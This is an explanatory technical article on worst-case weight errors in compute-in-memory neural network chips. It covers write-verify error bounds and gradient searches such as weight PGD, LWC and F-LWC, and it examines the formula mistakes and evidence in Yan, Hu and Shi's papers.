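# Worst-case weight errors within device limits: how small perturbations can collapse a neural network's accuracy

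## Why does a chip hold slightly wrong weights, and what limits the error?

Compute-in-memory (CiM) hardware multiplies a neural network's inputs by its weights inside the memory that stores the weights. The memory holds each weight as a physical quantity, usually an electrical conductance, and no programming method sets a conductance exactly. Every stored weight therefore differs a little from the weight that training produced. Engineers usually study how much these errors reduce accuracy on average. Fewer have looked for the combination of errors, each within the range the device allows, that reduces accuracy the most. In *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) did this for CiM chips and, in simulation, found combinations that reduced image classifiers' accuracy from normal to almost zero.

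The result depends on how large an error a single weight can have, which is 0.03 in the main experiments. Judging that limit requires knowing how a chip stores a weight and checks the stored value.

### Weights, crossbars and energy

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. To compute each number in a layer, it multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, which sets how strongly that number counts, and adds up the products. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, has about 105,000 weights, and ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, has about 11 million, according to *SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022), a paper on programming such chips faster.

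The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each possible class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly. Errors in the weights can therefore shift every score without reducing accuracy, as long as no wrong class overtakes the right one.

A conventional processor stores weights in one place and does arithmetic in another, so it has to move weights and intermediate results through several levels of memory. This takes a great deal of time and energy, a problem engineers call the memory wall. CiM avoids much of this movement by computing where the weights are stored. In their survey chapter *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) describe an early CiM design, ISAAC, with 14.8 times the throughput of a leading digital accelerator and 5.5 times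 lower energy use. The saving matters most for inference, the running of a network after training. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, report that inference can account for more than 90% of total energy and cost at scale. They also warn that converting signals between analog and digital form can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself.

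The multiplication happens in a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory device at every crossing. The chip applies a voltage to each row. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to the voltage on its row times its own conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents from all the devices on a column add up on the column wire. A column with conductances g₁ to gₙ and row voltages V₁ to Vₙ therefore delivers the current

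I = V₁g₁ + V₂g₂ + … + Vₙgₙ

which is the weighted sum that a layer needs. All columns deliver their sums at the same moment. Converters at the edges of the grid turn digital inputs into voltages and output currents back into digital numbers. Since a conductance cannot be negative, designers often give each weight a pair of devices, one for positive values and one for negative values, and subtract one current from the other. An error in a conductance goes straight into the sum.

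The devices are non-volatile memory (NVM) cells, which keep their conductance without power. Resistive memory (RRAM) has an insulating layer between two electrodes. A voltage drives defects such as oxygen vacancies through the layer until they form a conducting filament, and the opposite voltage breaks the filament. In phase-change memory (PCM), a short, strong pulse heats part of the material until it melts, leaving it in a glassy state that conducts poorly, while a gentler pulse lets it crystallise and conduct well. A ferroelectric transistor (FeFET) has an extra layer that keeps its electric polarisation without power. All three can also hold intermediate levels of conductance, so one device can store more than one bit. Typical devices store one to four bits.

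### Why a device misses its target

Two devices on the same chip that receive the same pulse end up with different conductances, because fabrication leaves small defects that differ from place to place. This device-to-device variation can follow a pattern, in which neighbouring devices are off in the same direction or a whole chip comes out high or low. A single device that receives the same pulse twice also ends up with two different conductances, because the physical process that changes the conductance, such as the movement of defects in an RRAM filament, is partly random. This is called cycle-to-cycle variation, and it comes from the material.

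The size of the cycle-to-cycle error does not appear to depend on the value the chip is meant to store, a finding that Yan and colleagues adopt from earlier measurements. The error is therefore a larger fraction of a small weight than of a large one. Yan and colleagues also treat the errors of different devices as independent, a simplification they describe as a proof of concept.

Because chips vary, developers also cannot train a network once, copy its weights to every chip and expect the same results. Ulmann and colleagues note that a network may need to be trained, or at least fine-tuned, on the particular hardware that will run it. Some researchers call this "mortal computation" because what the network has learned is tied to one physical object and is lost when that object stops working.

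### Write-verify

A single pulse is too imprecise for most purposes. The review *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* shows that pulses can control the average conductance of RRAM devices quite well, but individual devices vary widely around that average, which favours programming with feedback. The standard method is write-verify, which programs the device, reads it back, corrects it, and repeats until the error is below a set threshold.

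*A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* describes the loop used on the NeuRRAM chip. The engineers first measure a cell's conductance. If it is below the target, they apply a weak "set" pulse, which raises the conductance slightly, and measure again. If it is still too low, they apply another set pulse at a slightly higher voltage. They repeat this until the conductance falls within an acceptance range around the target or overshoots that range. If the conductance ends up too high, the cell needs a "reset" pulse, which lowers it.

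After each reading, the controller can thus set the cell, reset it or stop. In *HARP* (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), the error threshold for stopping is half of the smallest step that the readout can distinguish, and fine pulses move a cell by about a quarter of that step. Because a reading can be wrong, the controller stops adjusting a cell only after several readings in a row are within the threshold.

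The worst-case papers' assumptions about what write-verify can achieve come largely from one experiment. In *Two-step write-verify scheme and impact of the read noise*, Shim, Seo and Yu (2020) programmed an array of hafnium-oxide RRAM cells to hold two bits each, bringing the cells into their target ranges in two steps of at most ten set-and-reset loops each. A tighter threshold takes more loops, and so more time and energy.

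### From device error to weight error

Write-verify limits the error of each device. A weight usually occupies several devices, so its error depends on how their errors combine.

Suppose a weight has M bits and each device stores K of them. The weight then needs M/K devices. Device 0 holds the lowest K bits, device 1 the next K bits, and so on. To recover the weight, the chip multiplies the value of device i by 2^(iK) and adds up the results, much as a reader of a decimal number multiplies the digits by 1, 10 and 100. If write-verify leaves device i with an error nᵢ somewhere between −th and +th, the stored weight is

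W_stored = W_intended + n₀ + n₁ × 2^K + n₂ × 2^(2K) + …

The largest possible error arises when every nᵢ equals th, or every nᵢ equals −th. This is the weight perturbation bound:

th_g = th × (1 + 2^K + 2^(2K) + …), with one term for each device.

An 8-bit weight on 2-bit devices (M = 8 and K = 2) needs four devices, with multipliers of 1, 4, 16 and 64, which add up to 85. The table shows this for the weight 182, or 10110110 in binary, with a threshold of 0.09.

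| Device | Bits | Intended level | Multiplier | Contribution to the weight | Largest error it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 64 | 128 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 16 | 48 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 01 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | 85 | 182 | 7.65 |

The top device accounts for 64/85 of the bound, or about three quarters, so the other three together can move the weight by no more than a quarter of the bound. Each device error can take any value between its limits, so the weight can land anywhere between 174.35 and 189.65. It reaches either end only if all four errors are at their limits and in the same direction.

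An error of 7.65 means little without the range it belongs to. An 8-bit weight runs from 0 to 255, and 7.65/255 is 0.03. In general, the multipliers add up to (2^M − 1)/(2^K − 1), and full scale is 2^M − 1, so the bound as a fraction of full scale is

th / (2^K − 1)

For 2-bit devices this is th/3, whatever the number of bits in the weight. A 4-bit weight needs only two such devices, with multipliers of 1 and 4, and the fraction is the same. A 2-bit device has levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so its range is three steps wide. A threshold of 0.09 steps therefore allows an error of 3% of the device's range, and likewise 3% of the weight's range.

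The published figures do not quite match this arithmetic. Yan and colleagues write that programming continues until the difference is below 0.1, but give th as 0.06 in the same sentence and arrive at th_g = 0.03. Their journal version, *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023), repeats all three numbers. With K = 2, a threshold of 0.06 gives a bound of 0.02, and a threshold of 0.1 gives 0.033. The stated bound of 0.03 requires a threshold of 0.09, which is much closer to 0.1 than to 0.06.

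They cite their own *SWIM* paper for the 0.06, and the confusion may have started there. In *SWIM*, Yan and colleagues do program until the error is below 0.06, but their devices hold four bits, and their 0.03 is the standard deviation, or typical size, of the errors that remain. The later papers use 0.03 as a maximum. If 0.06 really was the threshold, the searches at 0.03 gave every weight 1.5 times the error that the device model permits.

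In the experiments, no weight may change by more than 0.03, which is 3% of full scale if the largest weight in the network counts as 1. Many weights in a trained network are far smaller than the largest. A weight at a tenth of full scale can be wrong by 30% of its own value, and one at 2% of full scale can change sign.

### How precise are current devices?

Recent hardware gives some idea of whether 3% is realistic. Syed, Coccia and colleagues at IBM Research (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads and Energy Efficient Writes*, built PCM devices with an added conducting layer that steadies the conductance. They programmed eighteen target levels ten times each to within ±2%. As a share of a 2-bit device's range, 2% corresponds to a threshold of 0.06, so a good prototype can reach the lower of the two thresholds in the worst-case papers. With a 1% tolerance,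 the same hardware performed full matrix-vector multiplications at more than 5 bits of effective precision, while comparable systems typically report 3 to 4. The array was small, at ten devices by eight.

An RRAM-type chip from 2025 shows a wider spread. *A memristor-based energy-efficient compressed sensing accelerator with hardware–software co-optimization for edge computing* describes a 64 × 64 array programmed to ten conductance levels between 2 and 20 microsiemens. The errors roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 microsiemens, or 2.8% of the range. On such a curve, more than a quarter of the devices miss their target by over 3% of the range, so 0.03 would be a typical error for this chip and could not serve as a limit.

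Single laboratory devices do far better. The review *Two‐Dimensional Flash Memory* reports one flash device, built from atomically thin materials, with 2,249 distinguishable conductance levels, equivalent to more than 11 bits. Millions of cells on a commercial chip are unlikely to match it soon. The 0.03 bound is therefore reasonable for present-day hardware, since the best PCM prototype has smaller errors and some working chips have larger ones.

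### What the bound leaves out

The derivation covers only the error present when programming ends. Conductances keep changing afterward, and the circuit reads them imperfectly.

Read noise makes a device's conductance appear slightly different each time the chip uses the device. Part of this noise is thermal, from the random motion of charge carriers. Another part, random telegraph noise, occurs when a defect inside the device temporarily traps a carrier, making the resistance jump between two values. Read noise can also make the controller accept a device that is outside the threshold, by shifting the verify reading inside it. Choi and colleagues argue that in smaller, lower-voltage circuits the verify reading, more than the write pulse, has become the weak point of the procedure. Their loop also has a maximum number of iterations, and a cell that has not settled by then keeps its remaining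 error.

Drift is a slow change in conductance over time. Syed and colleagues measured a median drift coefficient of 0.006 in the poorly conducting state of one version of their PCM device. Under the power law that engineers normally use for drift, the device loses about 8% of its conductance in that state as the time since programming grows a millionfold. This is a small absolute change because the conductance is already low. Conventional PCM devices drift up to twenty times faster.

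In *Impact of Multilevel Retention Characteristics on RRAM based DNN Inference Engine*, Shim, Meng and colleagues measured RRAM cells on a test chip. The average conductance shifted over time, most at the intermediate levels that multi-bit devices depend on, and the spread between cells widened at higher temperatures. A chip that met an error bound of 0.03 when it was programmed may no longer meet it after months in a warm enclosure, unless someone recalibrates it.

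All these effects push real errors beyond the bound. But the bound also includes combinations of errors that a real chip might never produce, because it assumes each device can take any error within its limits regardless of its neighbours. An 8-bit ResNet-18 needs roughly 45 million 2-bit devices, and the worst-case analysis treats every combination of their errors as possible.

### Monte Carlo runs and average accuracy

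Researchers rarely have thousands of chips to test, so they simulate them. They measure real devices and fit a statistical model, often a bell curve, to the errors. The computer then draws a random error for every device in the network, calculates the resulting weight errors, runs the test images through the altered network and records the accuracy. Each of these Monte Carlo runs represents one chip, and the computer draws new errors for the next run.

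Random errors partly cancel within a weight. If each of the four devices in the 8-bit example has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the weight's error has a standard deviation of σ × √(1 + 16 + 256 + 4096), or about 66σ. The multiplier is 85 when all four errors reach their limits together. Random errors cancel much more across the thousands of weights that feed into a layer.

Researchers repeat the runs until the distribution of accuracies stops changing. They usually do about 10,000 runs, which experience suggests is enough to estimate the mean precisely, though Yan and colleagues note that there is no theoretical guarantee of this. Papers then report the mean, often with a standard deviation. In *SWIM*, for instance, LeNet has an accuracy of 98.68% without device errors. Yan and colleagues simulated 3,000 chips with write-verify on every weight and found a mean accuracy of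 98.58%, with a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points.

By that measure, write-verify has nearly solved the problem, and for a phone that sorts photos it probably has. But a mean over 3,000 chips doesn't account for error patterns that occurred in none of them. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a short overview of the field, notes that earlier studies mostly report average accuracy, and that this average can stabilize after 100,000 simulation runs that still miss the worst failures by a wide margin. Finding those failures requires a search that chooses the errors deliberately.

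## How is the most damaging pattern of errors found?

A Monte Carlo run draws the errors first and then measures the accuracy. A worst-case search starts from the accuracy and adjusts the errors step by step to lower it. Yan and colleagues state the task as an optimisation problem. Let W be the trained weights and D a set of test images x with their correct labels t. ΔW is the full list of weight errors, one number for each weight, and f(W + ΔW, x) is the class the network picks for image x when its weights contain those errors. The problem is to choose ΔW so as to

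minimise the number of pairs (x, t) in D for which f(W + ΔW, x) = t,

subject to max |ΔW| ≤ th_g.

The constraint limits only the largest error, so all 105,000 weights of LeNet may be off by 0.03 at the same time, in any combination of directions. The allowed patterns therefore fill a box with one dimension for each weight and the intended weights at its centre.

The search adjusts one error for each weight instead of one for each device that stores it, which reduces the work. It still covers every possibility, because the device errors can add up to any weight error within the bound.

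### Why counting correct answers gives no direction

With millions of unknowns, the only practical searches use gradients, as training does. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss, a measure of error, would change if that weight increased slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. Training then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A search for harmful errors can use gradients to shift the weights in the direction that raises the loss.

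The loss has to vary with the network's scores, so it cannot be the number of correct answers. Suppose an image of a 7 gets a score of 7.2 for "7" and 5.1 for the runner-up, "1". A slight change in one weight might turn these scores into 7.19 and 5.12. The image is now closer to being misclassified, but the network still answers "7", so the count stays the same. The count changes only when the two leading scores cross, and then it jumps by one. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, so the gradient can't be used to tell a harmful change from a harmless one.

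### From altered images to altered weights

The obvious substitute is the loss used to train the network, which the search for damaging errors tries to raise instead of lower. For classifiers, this loss is usually cross-entropy. The softmax function converts the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the cross-entropy is −log of the probability given to the correct class. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

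Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, raised this loss by shifting weights, but their aim was to help networks withstand adversarial examples, not faulty hardware. Adversarial examples are images altered slightly to make a network misread them, and the standard defence is to train on such images. At each training step, Wu, Xia and Wang also shifted the weights in a harmful direction, calculated the training update from the shifted weights, and then removed the shift. This raised the best accuracy on altered test images from 52.79% to 55.39% for a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

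They disturbed the weights because an altered weight affects the network's answers to all images at once, whereas an altered image affects only the answer to that image. This reason applies directly to chips. They also compared searched shifts with random ones. A random shift had to be as large as a layer's weights before the loss clearly rose, but a searched shift did far more damage at 0.5% of the weights' size.

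Wu and his co-authors limited each layer's shift to a fraction of the size of that layer's weights, partly because many networks can be rescaled without changing what they compute. If the layers use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one can multiply one layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten, and the outputs stay the same. But a fixed limit of 0.03 for every weight would then be ten times smaller relative to the first layer and ten times larger relative to the second. Worst-case accuracy at a fixed limit therefore depends partly on how training scaled the layers. On a real chip, it would also depend on how the designers fit each layer's weights into the range of the devices.

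Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, made robustness to weight errors a goal in itself. They had in mind the rounding of weights to save memory, and attackers who tamper with stored weights. To test their networks they adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for altering images. Their version, weight PGD, works as follows:

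1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Calculate the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to every weight.
3. Increase each weight by a small step α if its gradient is positive, and decrease it by α if its gradient is negative.
4. If a weight is now further from its original value than the limit allows, move it back to the limit. This is called clipping.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 200 times in their tests.

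Only the sign of each gradient matters in step 3, because each weight has its own limit and there is no limit on the total change. If the loss were a linear function of the weights, the most harmful allowed change would move every weight, even one with little influence, to its limit in the direction that raises the loss. A real network's loss is not linear, so the method takes small steps and recalculates the signs after each one.

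A year later, Yan and colleagues applied the idea to CiM hardware. They took the limit on weight errors from write-verify and searched for the lowest accuracy possible within it. As a baseline, they used a "slightly" modified version of weight PGD. The original, by Tsai and colleagues, fixes the limit in advance and raises the loss as far as it can within it, which is already close to a worst-case search. Yan and colleagues instead describe it as a search for the smallest perturbation that makes an attack succeed, and they don't specify their modification, so the exact form of the baseline is uncertain.

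### The margin function

For their own method, Yan and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a function based on the gap between the leading scores. They adapted it from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, who altered images and left the weights alone. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a target class t chosen by the attacker. The condition "the network picks t" gives no useful gradient, for the same reason that the count gives none. They compared seven functions that could stand in for it, and the most effective was

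max( (highest score of any other class) − (score of t), 0 ).

This quantity is positive while another class scores higher than t, and it reaches zero when t's score equals the highest other score. Minimising it moves the network towards predicting t.

In the worst-case problem, t is the correct label and the aim is to move the network away from it. The two scores must therefore change places. If O_t is the score of the correct class and O_i the score of any class i, the margin function is

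p = max( O_t − max O_i, 0 ), where the inner maximum covers every class except t.

For the image of a 7, p starts at 7.2 − 5.1 = 2.1. After the slight weight change, it falls to 7.19 − 5.12 = 2.07, so p reflects harm that did not change the count. Once the network misreads the image, p is zero however wrong the answer becomes.

Both papers print the chosen function with the sign reversed. The 2022 paper keeps Carlini and Wagner's order of subtraction throughout, although t now stands for the correct label. In the 2023 journal version, Yan and colleagues corrected the list of candidate functions, which includes max(O_t − max O_i, 0), but still gave their choice as max(max O_i − O_t, 0). That expression is zero for every image the network classifies correctly and positive for its mistakes, so minimising it rewards correct answers. The experiments presumably used the right form, since the reported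 accuracies fell almost to zero, but anyone who programs the method from the printed formula will be searching for weight errors that improve the network.

The papers also make a smaller mistake in the condition that links p to accuracy. They state that an image is correctly classified if and only if p ≥ 0, but p can never be negative, so every image would count as correctly classified. The condition should be p > 0.

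The new problem is to minimise the sum of p over all images, within the same bound. If the sum reaches zero, the network gets no image right, apart from exact ties. Above zero, minimising the sum can conflict with minimising the number of correct answers. One error pattern might leave ten images correct with a margin of 0.1 each, for a sum of 1. Another might leave a single image correct with a margin of 5. Minimising the sum would select the first pattern, even though the second does more damage to accuracy.

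### LWC: putting a price on large errors

The search still has to keep the errors within the bound. Yan and colleagues' first method, Lagrange-based worst-case analysis (LWC), builds the bound into the quantity to be minimised:

c × (sum of p over all images) + (max |ΔW| − th_g)

The constant c sets the exchange rate between damage and the size of the largest error. With a large c, lowering the margins matters most and the errors grow. With a small c, the errors stay small and most images stay correct. Since th_g is a fixed number, subtracting it does not change which errors minimise the expression. The bound takes effect only through the choice of c:

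1. Pick a value of c.
2. Adjust ΔW by gradient descent until the expression stops falling. Yan and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and carries some momentum from earlier steps.
3. Check the largest error. If it is above th_g, c was too large. If it is below, c can go up.
4. Narrow the range of c by binary search, trying a value between the highest c that kept to the bound and the lowest that broke it. Stop at the largest c that keeps to the bound.
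5. Record the network's accuracy with the resulting errors.

Binary search works only if the largest error rises steadily with c, and on LeNet it did. Carlini and Wagner chose their constant similarly, but they looked for the smallest c that worked because they wanted the smallest change that succeeds. They also had a reason to avoid clipping with some optimisers. Clipping changes the values being optimised (pixels in their case, weights here), but the optimiser's momentum doesn't reflect the change. LWC never clips, so it doesn't have this problem.

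The search needs a lot of tuning. Across the six test networks, c ranges from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³, the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and the number of rounds of gradient descent from 10 to 500. The listed c for LeNet is 10⁻³, but the plot of how c affects LeNet covers only 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷. The listed value and the plot may use different scalings of the sum of margins, but a reader repeating the experiment cannot tell which range to use.

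Part of the difficulty probably comes from the term max |ΔW|. Its gradient is zero for every weight except the one with the largest error. At each step, the damage term can therefore change the errors in all the weights, while the size term limits only the largest error, or a few if several tie.

Yan and colleagues also state that some value of c gives the same solution as the original bounded problem. This is true of convex problems, whose loss surface is shaped like a single bowl, but it can fail for neural networks. If the bound is 0.03, for example, the largest error in the best solution may jump from 0.02 to 0.04 as c rises, without ever equalling 0.03. The binary search would then settle at 0.02 and leave a third of the allowed error unused.

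LWC is still much faster than Monte Carlo simulation. On ConvNet, a small network for CIFAR-10, LWC took 6 minutes on a graphics processor, while 100,000 Monte Carlo runs took 45 hours. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, LWC took two days and Monte Carlo took 160 days.

### F-LWC: fixed steps along the signs

Six minutes is still a long time when a researcher wants to compare hundreds of training settings, each of which needs its own search. Yan and colleagues therefore developed F-LWC, a faster version that drops the constant c. It starts with all errors at zero and repeatedly moves every weight by a fixed step η in the direction that lowers the sum of p. Like weight PGD, it uses only the sign of each gradient. It makes th_g/η passes through the data, so with η = 0.003 and a bound of 0.03 it makes ten. A larger η means fewer passes and a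 rougher result. F-LWC took about half as long as LWC on the four networks they compared, and they report a tenfold speedup with reasonable precision at larger step sizes.

The algorithm as printed does not keep the weight errors within the bound. It moves the weights after every mini-batch (a small group of images processed together), but sets the number of passes as if the weights moved only once per pass. With 10,000 images in mini-batches of 100, ten passes contain 1,000 moves. A weight whose gradient kept the same sign throughout would end up 1,000 × 0.003 = 3 away from its intended value, which is 100 times the bound.

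There are two simple repairs. The program can add up the gradients of all the mini-batches and move the weights once per pass, or it can clip the errors to the bound after every move. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm for a closely related problem, finding universal perturbations, which are single patterns of pixel changes that make a network misread many different images. The algorithm also moves after every mini-batch, but it clips the pattern to the allowed range each time.

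Yan and colleagues write that the errors in their comparison stay strictly within the bound, so their program presumably did something similar. If the F-LWC errors had exceeded 0.03, the low accuracies they caused would not show how much damage errors within the bound can do.

With clipping, F-LWC is essentially weight PGD with the margin function in place of cross-entropy. On ConvNet, weight PGD reduced accuracy to 10.00%, LWC to 4.27% and F-LWC to 1.51%. F-LWC has no Lagrange term, so accuracy can fall below 10% without one. The margin function, which LWC and F-LWC share, is the more likely cause, although Yan and colleagues report no test in which only the loss differs.

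### Why the margin can push accuracy below chance

Weight PGD ended at exactly 10.00% accuracy on both CIFAR-10 networks, 0.50% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 0.10% on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Each figure is one divided by the number of classes. The CIFAR-10 test set contains equal numbers of images from ten classes, so a network that gives the same answer to every image gets exactly 10% right. These figures suggest that weight PGD had driven each network to one constant answer and could not lower its accuracy further.

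The gradients may explain why accuracy stays at 10%. Suppose a damaged network answers "ship" to every image. Nine tenths of its answers are wrong, but the cross-entropy of those images can still rise without limit if the "ship" score keeps growing. The network classifies the real ships correctly and confidently, so their gradients are close to zero. Almost all of the gradient therefore comes from images the network already misclassifies, and following it to increase the loss makes the network favor "ship" even more strongly.

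*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower limits for the size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the scores of a single prediction. By these formulas, with ten classes, a prediction that gives the correct class a probability of 1% has a gradient at least ten times as large as one that gives it 99%. The paper studies semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image and an attacker has to change thousands of labels with one perturbation. Cross-entropy works poorly there because its gradient comes mostly from pixels that are already wrong.

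By contrast, the margin function has zero gradient for every misclassified image. For a correctly classified image, it pushes the correct class's score down and the runner-up's score up with equal strength, however confident the network is. In the ship example, only the images of ships would contribute, so the next step would change the weights to make the network misclassify ships. If this made another image correct again, that image would re-enter the sum, and later steps would work to misclassify it too. The search therefore has a gradient to follow as long as any image is still classified correctly.

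The LeNet that LWC damaged most fits this account. It classifies nearly all digits other than 1 as 1, but it classifies about six in ten of the actual 1s as 2 or 3. If the search had stopped once the network answered 1 for every image, all the 1s would still have been correct.

A pattern of weight errors is like a universal perturbation, since it has to spoil the answers to all the test images at once. Researchers who work on universal perturbations met the same difficulty and found a similar remedy. Shafahi and colleagues point out that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a perturbation could in principle maximise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong about a single image. They cap the loss of each image at a fixed value. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a "winner-takes-all tendency" in cross-entropy and also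 applies a cap. Beyond the cap the loss is flat, so an image stops influencing the search once the network is wrong enough about it, much as under the margin function.

### Why no search proves it has found the worst case

Any error pattern that a search finds within the bound sets an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy. Anyone can check this limit by loading the altered weights and running the test images. If the search reaches 4% accuracy, for example, the worst case is 4% or lower, and another pattern within the bound might still reach 3%.

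Gradient methods use only information about the loss near the current weights. They stop where no small step increases the loss, even though a far more harmful pattern may exist elsewhere within the error limits. Tsai and colleagues note that the exact worst-case loss is hard to determine even for a single image, because the loss surface has no simple shape with a single peak. Testing every pattern is infeasible, since LeNet would have 2^105,000 of them even if each error could only be +0.03 or −0.03.

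A search that reaches 0% accuracy on a set of images has found the worst case for those images, because accuracy cannot fall any lower. LWC reached 0% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet. When a search stops above 0%, a more damaging pattern may exist.

In 2022, Yan and colleagues presented their framework, LWC, as the only method that could effectively identify the worst case, and a chart in the paper labels its results "Actual". They reported a worst-case accuracy of 4.27% for ConvNet. In 2023 F-LWC, which needs less computation, found a pattern that left 1.51%. Yan and colleagues explain that LWC requires extensive tuning and that the earlier figure may not have been its best. That is plausible, but it also means that nothing in the 2022 experiments showed that the search had stopped too early. F-LWC is not reliably stronger either. On LeNet it reached only 11.31%, against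 7.35% for LWC, and on ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 it left 2.03% where LWC had reached zero. The 2026 overview by Qin and colleagues still describes what the search finds as the worst-case configuration.

The choice of optimiser alone can make a large difference to how much damage a search finds. Shafahi and colleagues searched for universal perturbations against a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% accuracy, using the same limit each time. Plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.56%, while three other optimisers, including Adam and PGD, reduced it to between 13% and 14%. Testing with plain gradient steps alone would therefore have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by a factor of three. According to Matyasko and colleagues, weak early attacks also led researchers to believe that segmentation networks were inherently more robust than image classifiers, until better attacks showed that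 they were just as vulnerable.

Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, compared several kinds of search on simulated optical hardware. Their networks calculate partly with light, and 32 physical settings, such as the alignment of lenses, can each vary within a tolerance. Among models trained with random variation in these settings, PGD or an evolutionary search found the worst device in 96 of 100 cases. Among models trained with the settings fixed at their nominal values, a method that changes one setting at a time did best in 13 of 20. Several of the worst devices had almost perfect optical alignment, so a search confined to the corners of the box, where every setting is at a limit of its tolerance, would have missed them. These searches covered only 32 dimensions, far fewer than a search on LeNet would.

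Roy and colleagues also use separate images for the search and for measuring the damage. They select the worst device on 64 samples and report its error on the rest. Yan and colleagues define the problem with one set, D, for both purposes, so some of the damage might be specific to those images. The collapse is so large that this is unlikely to change the overall conclusion, but it could matter for differences of a few percentage points.

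Ruling out a more damaging pattern than a search has found requires a mathematical upper bound on the damage. For the optical networks, the bound that Roy and colleagues calculated was hundreds of millions of times too loose over the full tolerance range. In practice, the best available check is to run several searches with different losses and starting points and keep the lowest accuracy. Using several searches matters most when a network appears to resist weight errors, because a training method can make gradients uninformative without removing the harmful patterns (gradient masking). A single search would then give a high estimate of worst-case accuracy that a better search could lower.

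## How far does accuracy fall?

Yan and colleagues ran their search on six pairs of networks and image collections. LeNet classifies MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. ConvNet classifies CIFAR-10. Three versions of ResNet-18 classify CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and the full ImageNet, respectively, and VGG-16 also classifies ImageNet. LeNet and ConvNet have 4-bit weights, and the other networks have 8-bit weights. The search could change each weight by at most 0.03.

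The table gives accuracy in percent, with computing time in brackets. The Monte Carlo column shows the lowest accuracy among 100,000 simulated chips with random errors. The last two columns show the accuracy after each search.

| Network and images | No errors | Worst of 100,000 Monte Carlo runs | Weight PGD | LWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12 | 97.34 (15 hours) | 13.44 (3.3 min) | 7.35 (5.5 min) |
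| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31 | 60.12 (45 hours) | 10.00 (4.2 min) | 4.27 (6 min) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14 | 88.77 (90 hours) | 10.00 (13.3 min) | 0.00 (20 min) |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23 | 25.33 (10 days) | 0.50 (40 min) | 0.00 (60 min) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75 | 43.98 (160 days) | 0.10 (33 hours) | 0.00 (48 hours) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59 | 66.43 (218 days) | 0.10 (42 hours) | 0.06 (64 hours) |

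With the weight errors that LWC found, ResNet-18 misclassifies every CIFAR-10 test image. VGG-16 normally classifies more than 70% of ImageNet images correctly, but with such errors it classifies about 30 out of 50,000 correctly.

Random errors do far less harm than worst-case errors. The worst chip with random errors lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy with LeNet and about 5 with VGG-16, though it lost 40 with ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. Yan and colleagues give the range of the random errors but not their distribution, which is needed to judge how likely a bad chip is.

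The LeNet figure of 7.35% is an average over three networks that started training from different random weights, with a standard deviation of 3.70 points. The standard deviation for ConvNet was only 0.33 points, and ResNet-18's accuracy fell to zero every time on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

LWC took about 1.5 times as long as weight PGD but was 80 to 450 times faster than the Monte Carlo runs.

### Do depth and rounding matter?

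Yan and colleagues conclude that deeper networks are more vulnerable because errors can build up from layer to layer. In the 2023 version, they also advise designers to be cautious about using ResNets where safety is critical. Their evidence is thin. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0.00% for ResNet-18 and 0.06% for VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, LWC did more damage to ResNet-18 than to ConvNet, but the faster F-LWC search did more damage to ConvNet. These two networks also differ in the number of bits per weight, so depth is not the only possible explanation. At a bound of 0.03, every network has collapsed, and the small differences that remain may depend mostly on how well each search happened to work.

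They also conclude that quantisation, the rounding of weights and layer inputs to a few bits, does not protect a network, since all six networks use it and all six failed. The experiment did not include unrounded versions of the same networks, so it cannot show whether rounding helps a little or makes things worse.

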